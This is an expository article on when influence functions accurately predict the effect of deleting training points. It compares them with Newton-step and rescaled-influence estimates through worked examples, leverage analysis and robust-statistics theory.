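# When influence functions correctly predict the effect of removing a training point from an overparameterised network

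## What influence functions estimate and the argument for trusting them

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if someone removed a single point from its training data. The direct way to find out is to delete the point, retrain and compare the two models. For a large model, this takes about as much computation as the original training, and it has to be repeated for each point. The formula needs only derivatives of the loss at the trained model.

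Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how strongly an estimate depends on individual observations. Machine-learning researchers now use them for data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) lists other uses, including cross-validation and machine unlearning (removing someone's data from a model without retraining it). Researchers have also applied the method to increasingly large models, including language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

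Retraining a model of that size once per training example to check the estimates is impractical, so confidence in them rests partly on small-scale tests and partly on a mathematical argument that the formula amounts to roughly one step of Newton's method towards the retrained model.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

Suppose there are n training points, and the model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each point i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits that point. Training looks for parameters that make the summed loss small:

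L(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)

θ̂ denotes the parameters at which training ends. If training also penalises large parameters, L includes the penalty, which remains when a point is removed. Many papers divide L by n, which doesn't move the minimum but divides the curvature by n, so the formulas below would gain a factor of 1/n.

Removing point i leaves the retained loss, L₋ᵢ(θ) = L(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ). Retraining on this loss gives new parameters θ̂₋ᵢ, and the difference θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ is the leave-one-out effect of point i. People usually care less about the parameters than about some output f of the model, such as its loss on a test example. The leave-one-out effect on f is f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂).

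With a single parameter, the first derivative of the loss is its slope, which is zero at a minimum, and the second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes. With p parameters, the slope becomes a list of numbers, one per parameter, called the gradient and written ∇L. The second derivatives form a p × p table called the Hessian. We write H for the Hessian of the summed loss at θ̂, and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on point i at θ̂.

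The derivation requires H to be invertible. Multiplying H by a small displacement of the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient, and multiplying H⁻¹ by a small change in the gradient gives the displacement that produces it. The inverse exists only if every nonzero displacement changes the gradient to first order. At a minimum of the loss, this means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so H is positive definite.

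A model is overparameterised when its number of parameters, p, exceeds the number of training points, n. Such a model can usually fit its training data exactly.

### Deriving the influence estimate

Deleting an observation is an all-or-nothing change, equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Because calculus deals with gradual changes, Jaeckel (1972), in the Bell Laboratories memorandum *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proposed lowering the weight only slightly and studying the limit as the reduction goes to zero.

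Let ε be the share of its weight that point i has lost. At ε = 0 the point counts in full, and at ε = 1 it is gone. For each ε, let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise L(θ) − εℓᵢ(θ), so that θ(0) = θ̂. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, which gives the optimality condition

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. The chain rule and the product rule turn that derivative into

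[∇²L(θ(ε)) − ε∇²ℓᵢ(θ(ε))] θ′(ε) − ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket drops out. What remains is Hθ′(0) = gᵢ, and hence θ′(0) = H⁻¹gᵢ. This is the speed at which the parameters start to move as point i begins to lose weight. Assuming that they keep this speed all the way from ε = 0 to ε = 1 gives the influence estimate:

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ

For an output f, one more use of the chain rule gives a predicted change of ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, a single number. (The raised T lays the gradient on its side, so that the product is a sum over parameters.)

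The derivation assumed that θ(ε) exists and varies smoothly. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) derive this from the implicit function theorem by assuming that the reweighted loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive constant in every direction. The minimum is then unique for each ε.

The plus sign appears because the formula predicts the effect of removing a point. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a minus sign because it defines influence as the effect of adding weight to a point, as is usual in statistics. In the removal convention, a positive predicted change in test loss means that the point was helping the model on that test example. The removed point's own predicted change in loss is gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, which is positive whenever H is positive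 definite and gᵢ is not zero. This confirms the sign, since we expect the model to get worse on an example it no longer trains on.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Fitting a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss ½(θ − xᵢ)² for each value, gives the mean, 4. At θ = 4 the loss on the value 10 has gradient 4 − 10 = −6, and each of the five points contributes a second derivative of 1, so H = 5. The influence estimate for removing the 10 is therefore −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four values is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is a fifth too small, because the formula divides by the curvature of all five points when only four are left.

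### From robust statistics to neural networks

Jaeckel wanted a method similar to the jackknife that needed less computation. The jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn and combines the results into a measure of the estimate's variance. Two years later, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied much the same derivative in its own right. He viewed an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data and took its first derivative to see how sensitive the estimator is to small changes in that distribution.

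Neither purpose required the derivative to predict the effect of deleting a particular point from a particular dataset. That use developed in regression diagnostics, where statisticians looked for the observations that most affected a fitted line. The datasets were small (Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters), so statisticians could often compute the effect of a deletion exactly. Cook (1986), whose earlier work had done much to establish these diagnostics, remarked that the influence curve depends on the true underlying distribution, and that for case-deletion diagnostics it "may be more of a hindrance than a help".

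Koh and Liang brought the method into modern machine learning. Forming and inverting H is infeasible for a model with millions of parameters, so they used iterative methods to compute products of H⁻¹ with a vector without forming H. They also tested the estimates against real retraining. Their main test used logistic regression, whose loss is convex, on 55,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The model had 7,840 parameters and a penalty on large parameters. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. Predicted and actual changes in test loss "matched closely", and they report that the pattern held for other test images. This selection limits the test somewhat, because it would have excluded any training image with a small estimated influence but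 a large real effect.

A second experiment used a small convolutional network that had not fully converged. On the 100 most influential points, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This result made the method look promising for deep learning. But the network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST, about 5,500 images. Neither model was overparameterised in the sense given above.

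Later comparisons on neural networks gave worse results. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates matched leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Grosse and colleagues write that for neural networks the estimates have proved "a poor match to the counterfactual that motivated them", and they validate their own computations against a different target.

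### Three measures of success

Much of the disagreement over whether influence functions "work" arises because people measure different things. Someone who wants to know how much a prediction would change needs an estimate of the right size. The natural measure is the error between the predicted and actual leave-one-out effects, preferably as a fraction of the actual effect. Absolute error can make a useless method look accurate. Removing a typical point from a large dataset changes very little, so a formula that always returned zero would have a tiny absolute error.

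Choosing which training points to inspect first requires only the order of their effects, so the usual measure is the correlation between predicted and actual effects across points. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks.

The third measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. One draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For a given test example, the attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the points in its subset. With influence estimates, a point's score is the negative of the predicted change from removing it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs over the subsets, averaged over test examples.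 Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models were enough for a stable value. According to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, the score has become a standard metric in the field. They define it using the expected output for each subset, which is estimated in practice by averaging over several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

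A high correlation can sit next to a large error in size. Take three invented training points, with these effects on the loss at some test example:

| Removed point | Actual change in test loss | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Every prediction is 90 per cent too small, yet both correlations equal exactly 1, because each true effect is ten times its prediction and the order is unchanged. If the true effects add up when several points are removed together, the LDS over subsets of points like these is also 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right magnitude.

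The same pattern appears in real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points from logistic-regression models on five datasets. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the absolute and relative errors were often large. Most predictions were too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the same weakness in high-dimensional models, where the estimate tends to be qualitatively right but wrong about the size of the change.

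### The argument as four premises

The argument for trusting the influence estimate is based on Newton's method. A Newton step approximates a function by the quadratic with the same value, slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. Koh and Liang describe their formula as a quadratic approximation to the loss followed by a single Newton step. At θ̂, the retained loss has gradient −gᵢ, because the full gradient is zero and removing point i subtracts gᵢ from it. One Newton step on the retained loss therefore moves the parameters by an inverse Hessian times gᵢ, which is the influence estimate except that the Hessian leaves out point i. The estimate is good if the two Hessians are nearly the same and the step ends near the parameters that retraining would reach.

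Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Training ended at a minimum of the summed loss, and the curvature there is invertible.
2. Removing one point barely changes the curvature.
3. The curvature is nearly constant along the step from the trained parameters.
4. Retraining without the point reaches the minimum near the trained parameters.

The conclusion is that H⁻¹gᵢ lies close to the leave-one-out effect θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂.

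The derivation uses both halves of premise 1. Because the gradient of the training loss is zero at θ̂, the gradient there after the deletion is determined by the removed point's gradient alone. The formula also requires the Hessian to have an inverse. Authors often make a stronger assumption. For example, *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting the internal activations of language models, starts the standard derivation from a unique optimum with a positive definite Hessian.

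Premise 2 allows the Hessian of all n points to replace the Hessian of the remaining n − 1. In the example with the mean, these Hessians were 5 and 4, and the difference accounted for the whole error. Premise 3 concerns the shape of the retained loss. If that loss is exactly quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere and a Newton step lands on the minimum. Otherwise, the step misses by an amount that depends on how much the curvature changes along the way.

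The first three premises can show at most that the retained loss has a minimum close to where the estimate points. Premise 4 adds a claim about the training procedure, that training would end at that minimum. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression, this follows from the loss, because a convex loss with a penalty on large parameters has a single minimum and any training run that converges must reach it.

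The words "barely", "nearly" and "near" in the premises need numbers, and how strict those numbers must be depends on the use. The conclusion is about the size of the change, but a user who only wants to rank training points can tolerate a violation that shrinks every estimate by about the same factor, as in the case of A, B and C. If the factor differs from point to point, the ranking may be wrong too.

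## The influence estimate and the Newton step are different approximations

Premise 2 allows the curvature of all n training points to stand in for the curvature of the n − 1 that remain. To see what this substitution costs, write Hᵢ for the Hessian of point i's own loss at θ̂. The retained loss has Hessian H − Hᵢ, so the two estimates of the change in the parameters are

influence estimate: H⁻¹gᵢ

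Newton-step estimate: (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

The influence estimate and the Newton step both subtract the removed point's gradient, but only the Newton step also subtracts its curvature.

With one parameter and similar points, leaving Hᵢ in H does little harm, because H is a sum over n points and each accounts for about 1/n of it. When there are many parameters, however, the curvature is spread over many directions, and one point can supply a large part of it in the direction that matters for its own removal.

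### Leverage

In linear and logistic regression, we can compute the difference exactly. In both, the loss on point i depends on the parameters only through a score xᵢᵀθ, where xᵢ is the point's feature vector. Let sᵢ and wᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that score. By the chain rule, the point's gradient is gᵢ = sᵢxᵢ and its Hessian is Hᵢ = wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. For linear regression with loss ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)², sᵢ is the prediction minus the target and wᵢ is 1. For logistic regression, sᵢ = p̂ᵢ − yᵢ and wᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ is the model's predicted probability that the point belongs to class 1.

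The matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that it is built from a single vector. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

(H − wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + wᵢH⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = wᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the leverage of point i. Multiplying both sides by gᵢ turns the last term into hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) times H⁻¹gᵢ, and adding the first term gives

(H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

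For a single point in these models, the influence estimate and the Newton step move the parameters in the same direction, but the Newton step is longer by a factor of 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the point's leverage. At a leverage of 0.01 the two differ by about one per cent, and at 0.5 the Newton step is twice as long.

The leverage hᵢ is point i's share of the loss's curvature along v = H⁻¹xᵢ, the direction in which the influence estimate moves the parameters. The full loss has curvature vᵀHv along v, of which point i contributes wᵢ(xᵢᵀv)², and dividing the second quantity by the first gives exactly hᵢ. When the loss is convex, the other points and the penalty can't contribute negative curvature, so hᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Removing the point leaves only a fraction 1 − hᵢ of the curvature along v to limit how far the parameters move.

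In linear regression, leverage is also the amount the model's prediction for a point shifts when that point's target changes by one unit. In logistic regression, leverage includes the weight p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), which is at most ¼ and nearly zero when the model is confident, so a point with unusual features can have small leverage if the model gives it a probability close to 0 or 1.

Without a penalty, the leverages of all n points add up to p, the number of parameters. (Their sum is the trace of H⁻¹Σwᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, and this product is the identity matrix when there is no penalty.) The average leverage is then p/n. A regression with 10 parameters and 10,000 points has an average leverage of 0.001, so premise 2 holds for all but very unusual points. With half as many parameters as points, the average is 0.5. A penalty lowers the leverages, and when p exceeds n, generally only the penalty keeps them below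 1.

### A three-point example

Suppose we fit y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5). Each point contributes x² to the curvature, so H = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The fitted slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 12/6 = 2. The third point contributes 4 of the 6, so its leverage is 2/3.

At θ = 2 the model predicts 4 for the third point, whose target is 5, and the gradient of that point's loss is −2. The influence estimate divides this gradient by the curvature of all three points, giving a change of −2/6 and a slope of about 1.67. The Newton step uses only the curvature of the two remaining points, which is 2, giving a change of −2/2 and a slope of 1. The Newton step is exact here because the remaining points lie on the line y = x. The influence estimate gives a third of the correct change, as the removed point's leverage of 2/3 implies.

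Each of the other two points has leverage 1/6. The influence estimate for removing one of them is 0.17 and the true change is 0.20, so the shortfall is much smaller. According to the influence estimates, removing the third point has twice the effect of removing one of the others, but the true effect is five times as large. The estimates still rank the points correctly here, but the ranking can be wrong in other cases. If point A has an estimated effect of 0.30 and leverage 0.1, while point B has an estimated effect of 0.20 and leverage 0.6, the Newton steps are 0.33 for A and 0.50 for B, which reverses their order.

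Removing the third point gradually shows where the missing distance goes. When the point has lost a share ε of its weight, the fitted slope is

θ(ε) = 2 − (1/3) · ε / (1 − 2ε/3).

At ε = ½ the slope has fallen only to 1.75. It falls by another 0.75 in the second half, because the curvature that resists changes in the slope decreases as the point loses weight. By the end the slope is changing nine times as fast as at the start, but the influence estimate extrapolates from the starting rate.

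The Newton step was exact here because squared loss is quadratic. For a quadratic retained loss with any number of parameters, the gradient at any θ is exactly −gᵢ + (H − Hᵢ)(θ − θ̂). Setting this to zero gives the Newton step, θ = θ̂ + (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ, which is the unique solution as long as H − Hᵢ is invertible. The influence estimate can be wrong even when the loss is quadratic. In the three-point example, the curvature never changes with θ, so premise 3 holds exactly, but the estimate still misses two-thirds of the effect.

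Predicting a change in loss brings in a further approximation. The usual formula multiplies the estimated movement of the parameters by the gradient of the output, as if the output were a straight line. One can instead recompute the output at the estimated parameters. For the third point's own loss, ½(5 − 2θ)², the results are:

| Method | Slope after removal | Change in loss, from the gradient | Change in loss, recomputed |
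|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Newton step | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 4.00 |

Even with exactly the right parameters, the gradient version of the Newton step can give only half of the true change in a point's own loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) derives general formulas for this comparison, to find the training points whose presence an attacker could most easily detect. For linear regression, the formulas show that at a leverage of 0.1 the gradient version of the influence estimate gives about 85 per cent of the true change, and the Newton version about 95 per cent. At a leverage of 2/3, the figures are 17 and 50 per cent. In logistic regression, the Newton version is again 1/(1 − hᵢ) times the influence version.

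### Deletion in logistic regression

The loss in logistic regression isn't quadratic, and the retrained parameters have no closed-form solution. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, therefore approximated them by taking one Newton step from the fitted model. He built his diagnostics from quantities that the ordinary fit already produces, so with suitable software they would need almost no extra computation. The Newton step likewise adds little computation to the influence estimate, which already requires H⁻¹xᵢ, because one more multiplication gives the leverage.

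Statistical software still includes these diagnostics. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, from the documentation of the widely used package SAS, gives a formula for the approximate change in the parameters after deleting an observation, with 1 − h in the denominator. So for this task statisticians adopted the Newton step rather than the influence estimate. The claim that influence functions inherit the accuracy of a Newton step does not account for this denominator, which the influence estimate lacks.

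Breheny writes in lecture notes on regression that one-step approximations are usually good but may be far from the true value when one point has a very large influence. The curvature can change more over a long step, which is a failure of premise 3, not premise 2.

### Removing groups of points

The influence estimate's error relative to retraining is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the Newton step and the other between the Newton step and retraining. Removing many points at once makes both differences larger and easier to tell apart. Koh and colleagues used this split to explain the errors in their group experiments.

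They had tried to make the influence estimate fail. For most of their datasets they built 1,700 groups, some at random and many from points with similar features or similar gradients, from a single class, or from the points with the largest estimated influence on some test example. The Newton step still tracked retraining closely on the datasets where they computed it, with somewhat more error on a hospital dataset of 20,000 points and 127 features. Most of the influence estimate's error therefore came from including the removed points' curvature, and little from curvature changing along the step.

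The influence estimate was reliably too small except when removing a group lowered the loss on a test example. The convexity of the logistic test loss helps explain this exception. For any given movement of the parameters, the true change in loss is at least as high as the linear prediction. This makes the shortfall worse when the loss rises and offsets some of it when the loss falls.

Koh and colleagues show that, for removing k identical copies of one point, the Newton step equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh, where h is the leverage of each copy. In the three-point example, each copy of (1, 1) has leverage 1/6. The influence estimate for removing both is 1/3, and dividing it by 1 − 2/6 gives 1/2, which matches the actual rise in the slope from 2 to 2.5. A cluster of similar points can therefore have a large joint leverage even when each point's leverage is small.

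For a group of different points, a matrix replaces the single factor, and it can change the direction of the influence estimate as well as its length. Koh and colleagues used this to build a counterexample with 120 artificial training points in 60 dimensions. They searched for the pairs of points whose removal gave the largest angle between the two estimated movements, then solved for a test input on which the two predictions were roughly uncorrelated. For some pairs the predictions had opposite signs. Because they chose the pairs adversarially, the example shows only that such failures are possible. In a second example, each group they removed consisted of copies of a single point, so the two estimates had the same direction, and they varied how much curvature the remaining points supplied. The influence estimate was always too small, but by such different amounts that a group with a small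 estimated influence could have a large effect.

Real data behaved much better than these examples, and Koh and colleagues left open why. They did find that stronger regularisation increased the correlation.

### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step takes a lot of computation for groups, because each new group requires inverting another matrix. Influence estimates for a group's members add up to the estimate for the group, but Newton steps don't, so one can't use them to find the most influential group of a given size by scoring the points separately and taking those with the highest scores.

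Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They compute the Newton step for each point on its own and, for a set T of removed points, add up the results:

rescaled influence of T = sum over i in T of (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

In linear and logistic regression, rescaled influence divides each point's influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ before adding. When T contains one point, the result is the Newton-step estimate, so the method adds nothing to Pregibon's diagnostics for leave-one-out effects. The method's contribution is summing the rescaled estimates when T contains several points.

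Rescaled influence sums the single Newton steps, so it corrects for each point's own curvature but ignores the overlap between points. For the two copies of (1, 1), the single Newton steps are 0.2 each, so the rescaled influence of the pair is 0.4. The plain influence estimate is 0.33 and the true change is 0.5. Rescaled influence falls short because the step for each copy is computed as if the other copy's curvature would remain. Duplicates are a hard case, but Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the gap between rescaled influence and the full Newton step is small when different points curve the loss in nearly unrelated directions, which is typical of random data in many dimensions.

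They tested the method on logistic regression with six datasets. For five of them, a pretrained network first converted each image, text or sound clip into a fixed list of features, called an embedding, and they trained only the logistic regression on these embeddings. For the sixth, the Enron emails, they used word counts instead.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Training points | Features per point |
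|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cat vs Dog | Images | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Truck vs Automobile | Images | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | Images of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training points (roughly 2 to 90 points on DogFish). Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar points, and some came from the points with the largest influence estimates. After each removal they refitted the model and measured the change in its predictions on test examples, in its test loss, and in its loss on a training set that included the removed points. In scatter plots of predicted against actual changes,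 the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect prediction in nearly every case and agree with the full Newton step. The plain influence estimates typically underestimate the changes. Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge that the rescaled estimates also have visible errors on ESC-50 and some versions of IMDB.

If the failure of premise 2 causes the error, the error should grow as leverages rise. Two further experiments tested this. The first used smaller and smaller samples of the IMDB reviews while keeping the 512 features. With far more points than features, the plain and rescaled estimates were similar. As the number of points fell, the plain estimate became less accurate, while the rescaled one stayed mostly accurate. The second experiment kept the DogFish data fixed and varied the strength of the penalty, ½λ‖θ‖². The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, and removing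 points doesn't change that contribution, so a large λ makes every leverage small. The plain influence estimate became accurate only under strong regularisation, while the rescaled estimate worked across the range.

Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that leverage also explains why influence estimates so often correlate with the true effects, a question that Koh and colleagues left open. If most points have similar leverages, dividing by 1 − hᵢ multiplies all their influence estimates by about the same factor, so the original estimates are too small but in the right order. In the Cat vs Dog results, where the factors differed, groups chosen in different ways followed different relationships between estimated and actual effect. The plain influence estimate no longer put the groups in the right order, but the rescaled estimate remained accurate.

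Only one of their experiments removed a single point. They took a test image from the Truck vs Automobile task, added it to the training data with the wrong label, and trained the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's score for it. The plain influence estimate tended to understate the change, and the rescaled estimate came much closer to the result of retraining. The difference matters in practice because people use influence functions to search for mislabelled or malicious training data.

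DogFish has more features than training points, so its model is overparameterised, but the loss is convex and the penalty gives it exactly one minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins used a very strict stopping rule to make each training run reach that minimum. Premises 1 and 4 therefore held by design, and the accuracy of the Newton step indicates that premise 3 held well enough too. The experiments therefore test premise 2 on its own, and the plain influence estimate fails that test when leverages are high.

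The experiments don't show how well the Newton step works in a network that trains all its layers. Rubinstein and Hopkins treat logistic regression with many features as a "model organism", a simple case meant to help us understand larger models, but they list the restriction to it among their limitations. When earlier layers train as well, the loss on a point no longer depends on the parameters through one linear score. Its Hessian then includes second derivatives of the network and can be negative in some directions, so dividing the influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ doesn't generally give the Newton step.

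## What stability means in robust statistics and what it can justify

People who defend the influence estimate often point to its origin in robust statistics, the study of estimators that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong or the assumed model is slightly off. But although that theory is fifty years old, Rubinstein and Hopkins report that nobody before them had analysed how accurately the formula predicts deletions from a finite dataset without assuming unrealistically strong convexity. They say statisticians had used influence functions widely as a proof technique.

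Robust statistics mostly deals with a different problem, which is how far bad data can move an estimator and how to limit that movement. Statisticians were led to this problem by results like one in *Robust Statistical Methods* (Nagy, 2025), which compares two estimators of the standard deviation, one based on squared deviations from the mean and the other on absolute deviations. On perfectly normal data, the squared version is about 12 per cent more efficient, but that advantage disappears if just two observations in a thousand come from a normal distribution three times as wide.

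### Estimators as functions of a distribution

Let P be a distribution of data and T(P) the value of an estimator on P. For the mean, T(P) is the expected value under P. For a trained model, T(P) is the parameter vector that minimises the average loss under P. A dataset of n points corresponds to the distribution Pₙ, which gives each point probability 1/n.

Now mix in a small share s of other data. If δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the value x, the contaminated distribution is (1 − s)P + sδₓ. The influence curve, which Hampel studied, is the rate at which the estimator starts to move:

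IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − s)P + sδₓ) − T(P)] / s as s falls to 0

For the mean, IF(x) = x − T(P). For a model trained on Pₙ without a penalty, the curve's value at training point i is −nH⁻¹gᵢ, which is the influence estimate multiplied by −n. The minus sign appears because the curve describes adding weight rather than removing it, and the n appears because the curve refers to the average loss.

Hampel's gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all possible x. A small share s of bad data can move the estimator by at most about s times this number. Nagy warns that this approximation needs further conditions, and that some estimators with a finite gross-error sensitivity still move a long way under small contamination.

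The breakdown point measures resistance to larger amounts of bad data, and is the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because a single value can move it any distance if that value is extreme enough. The median's is ½, because its movement stays bounded until bad data make up half the sample.

An estimator is qualitatively robust if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, uniformly across large sample sizes. Small changes in the data distribution include gross errors in a few observations and slight rounding of all of them. Hampel proved that an estimator, written as a function T of the data distribution, is qualitatively robust at a distribution P whenever T is continuous at P, meaning that T(Q) approaches T(P) as Q converges to P in distribution.

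### Deletion as negative contamination

Deleting point i from a dataset of n points is also contamination, with a negative share. With x = xᵢ and s = −1/(n − 1), every other point has weight (1 + 1/(n − 1)) × 1/n = 1/(n − 1), and point i has weight 1/(n − 1) − 1/(n − 1) = 0.

The von Mises expansion, which dates from the 1940s, separates an estimator's movement from P to another distribution Q into a first-order part and a remainder:

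T(Q) − T(P) = (average of IF over Q) + R

The influence curve averages to zero over the n training points, so its average over the points other than i is −IF(xᵢ)/(n − 1). Writing P₋ᵢ for the distribution without point i, we get

T(P₋ᵢ) − T(Pₙ) = −IF(xᵢ)/(n − 1) + R.

For a trained model, the first term on the right is n/(n − 1) times H⁻¹gᵢ. The factor n/(n − 1) appears because the other points' weights rise to keep the total at 1. In the earlier example with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it turns the influence estimate of −1.2 into the correct change of −1.5. It works there because every point has leverage 1/5, so the leverage correction 1/(1 − h) is also 5/4. In the three-point regression, the third point needed a correction of 3, but n/(n − 1) is only 1.5.

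The expansion only defines R until someone shows that R is small. To show this, statisticians use several notions of differentiability, which Nagy distinguishes by how uniformly R/t goes to zero as the size t of the change shrinks. Gâteaux differentiability requires this in each direction separately, and Fréchet differentiability requires it uniformly over all bounded sets of directions. The influence curve requires less than either, since it involves only contamination by single values. These conditions all concern the limit as t goes to zero, so none of them determines how large R is at s = −1/(n − 1).

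### Bounded movement and a small remainder

Let Δ be the true change in an estimator from removing a point, and let R be the error in the first-order estimate of Δ. A stability result gives a bound B such that |Δ| ≤ B. Justifying the first-order estimate requires a different result, that |R| is small compared with |Δ|.

A stability result puts only a weak limit on the error of the influence estimate. If the true change and the predicted change both have size at most B, they can differ by at most 2B. Always predicting no change would give an error of at most B. So a bound on the size of the changes, by itself, gives a better error guarantee for predicting zero than for using the influence estimate.

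The mean and the median show how little the two properties have to do with each other. The influence curve of the mean, x − T(P), grows without limit as x moves away, so its gross-error sensitivity is infinite. The median has a bounded influence curve wherever the data have a positive density at the median. Removing each point in turn from the dataset {0, 1, 10} gives these results (when two values remain, the median is halfway between them):

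| Removed value | Change in mean | First-order prediction | Change in median | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.83 | +1.83 | +4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.33 | +1.33 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.17 | −3.17 | −0.5 | 0 |

The prediction for the mean is exact for every dataset because the mean is a linear function of the distribution, so R is zero however extreme the removed value is. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000,000, the mean is 200,002, and the formula correctly predicts that removing the last value lowers the mean to 2.5. Nagy points out that the expansion is exact even though the mean is not Fréchet differentiable.

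The median of 0, 1 and 10 is 1. As the 10 gradually loses weight, the median stays at 1 until that weight reaches zero, because until then neither 0 nor 10 has half of the total weight. The initial rate of change is therefore zero, and so is the predicted change. Deleting the 10 actually lowers the median by half the gap between 0 and 1, to 0.5. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would not alter this drop, and in this sense the median is robust. It would, however, alter the effect of removing the 0, which would then raise the median from 1 to 500.5.

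Newton's method doesn't help either, because it needs a nonzero second derivative to divide by. The median minimises the sum of the absolute losses |θ − xᵢ|. The graph of each loss is two straight lines meeting at a corner, so its second derivative is zero away from the corner and undefined at it. After the 10 is removed, the retained loss is flat between 0 and 1 and has a corner at the starting point θ = 1.

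When the influence function is used to predict how removing one point changes the sample median, the absolute error shrinks as the sample grows, but the relative error does not. For a distribution with density f at its median, the influence curve has height 1/(2f) on either side. In a large sample with an odd number of points n, the formula then predicts that removing a value above the median lowers the median by 1/(2f(n − 1)). The true change is half the gap between the median and the next value below it. These gaps average about 1/(nf), so the prediction is right on average. But the gap's standard deviation across samples is about equal to its mean, however large n is.

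An estimator's deletion formula can be exact even when the estimator is extremely sensitive to outliers, and useless even when the estimator is about as robust as possible.

### Large-sample theory and single deletions

The main use of the von Mises expansion in statistics is to describe sampling error, the difference between an estimate from n observations and its value for the whole population. For a Fréchet-differentiable estimator, Nagy proves under mild conditions that

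√n (T(Pₙ) − T(P)) = (1/√n) × (sum of IF(xᵢ)) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

Together with the central limit theorem, this gives the estimator's approximate distribution and variance. The theorem only requires the remainder to be small compared with 1/√n, but removing one point typically changes an estimate by an amount of order 1/n. With 10,000 observations, sampling error is of order 1/100 and the effect of a deletion is of order 1/10,000. A remainder of 1/1,000 would hardly matter when approximating the distribution or variance, but it would be ten times as large as the effect that data attribution is meant to predict.

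The median illustrates this too. It obeys the usual large-sample formula for its variance, although the same influence curve can't predict individual deletions.

### Algorithmic stability

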